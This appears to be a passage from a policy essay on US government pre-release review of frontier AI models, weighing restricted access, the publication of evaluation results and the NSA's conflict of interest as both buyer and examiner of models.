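John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, told The National that the country was heading for a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. On this view, a list of approved users is objectionable even if officials choose well, because people use these models to write, study and argue.

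The objection seems too strong for a short hold, since people could still use the previous model to write and argue during the GPT-5.6 preview. It is stronger for abilities the public may never get, such as the full hacking capabilities of Mythos 5. A journalist or academic who cannot use that model can't check what its maker and the government say about it.

Companies had already begun to restrict access to their models without government involvement, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so ending government access would not stop companies from controlling who can use them. Government involvement could even make restrictions more accountable, since officials answer to voters and the courts.

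So far, the White House has withheld the framework and the records of whom it approved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same standard could apply to an agency's verdict on a model.

Much of that evidence could be public. The British and American testers published K3's scores a week after its announcement, along with the number of tasks, the margins of error and how the simulated network was easier than a real one. They did this without explaining how to carry out an attack. The NSA could publish similar results for American models after their release, though it would probably have to withhold classified test questions and the threshold.

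### Can a customer also be an impartial examiner?

In June, the president asked national security agencies both to buy more from AI companies and to examine their models. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo that called for deeper partnerships with these companies. Six days before that report, the executive order had authorized the NSA director to decide which models are covered.

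The department's interests could distort its judgement in either direction. It may play down the faults of a model it wants quickly, or exaggerate the risks of a supplier it distrusts. An intelligence agency might want longer exclusive access to a model that finds flaws nobody else knows about. A company therefore has reason to doubt the department's judgement, but the conflict of interest alone doesn't show whether releases would come earlier or later.

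The department's relations with suppliers may affect its view of risk. The main evidence is that it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract dispute. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, also publicly criticised OpenAI's position on open-weight models, according to *Debate on Open-Weight Models*. But Michael doesn't run the NSA. The agency kept testing Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, so it evidently did not treat the dispute as a reason to avoid the company's models. No public report shows that the NSA has favoured or punished a supplier in a review, although secrecy would make this hard to detect.

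The main argument for having the NSA review models is that few other agencies know as much about hacking. As a customer, the NSA also has a good reason to look for faults, because its own networks will depend on the model. The Commerce Department's testing centre is far smaller, and moving the reviews there would not guarantee impartiality either, since the department imposed the June export controls.

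The government could keep the NSA's expertise and still reduce the conflict by dividing the work. The NSA would measure how well a model hacks, while an agency that buys no military AI would decide which partners get the model and for how long. Britain already keeps its testing institute outside the defence ministry. The deciding agency could require the NSA to explain any request for more time, and an independent reviewer with a security clearance could check whether models with similar scores were treated alike.
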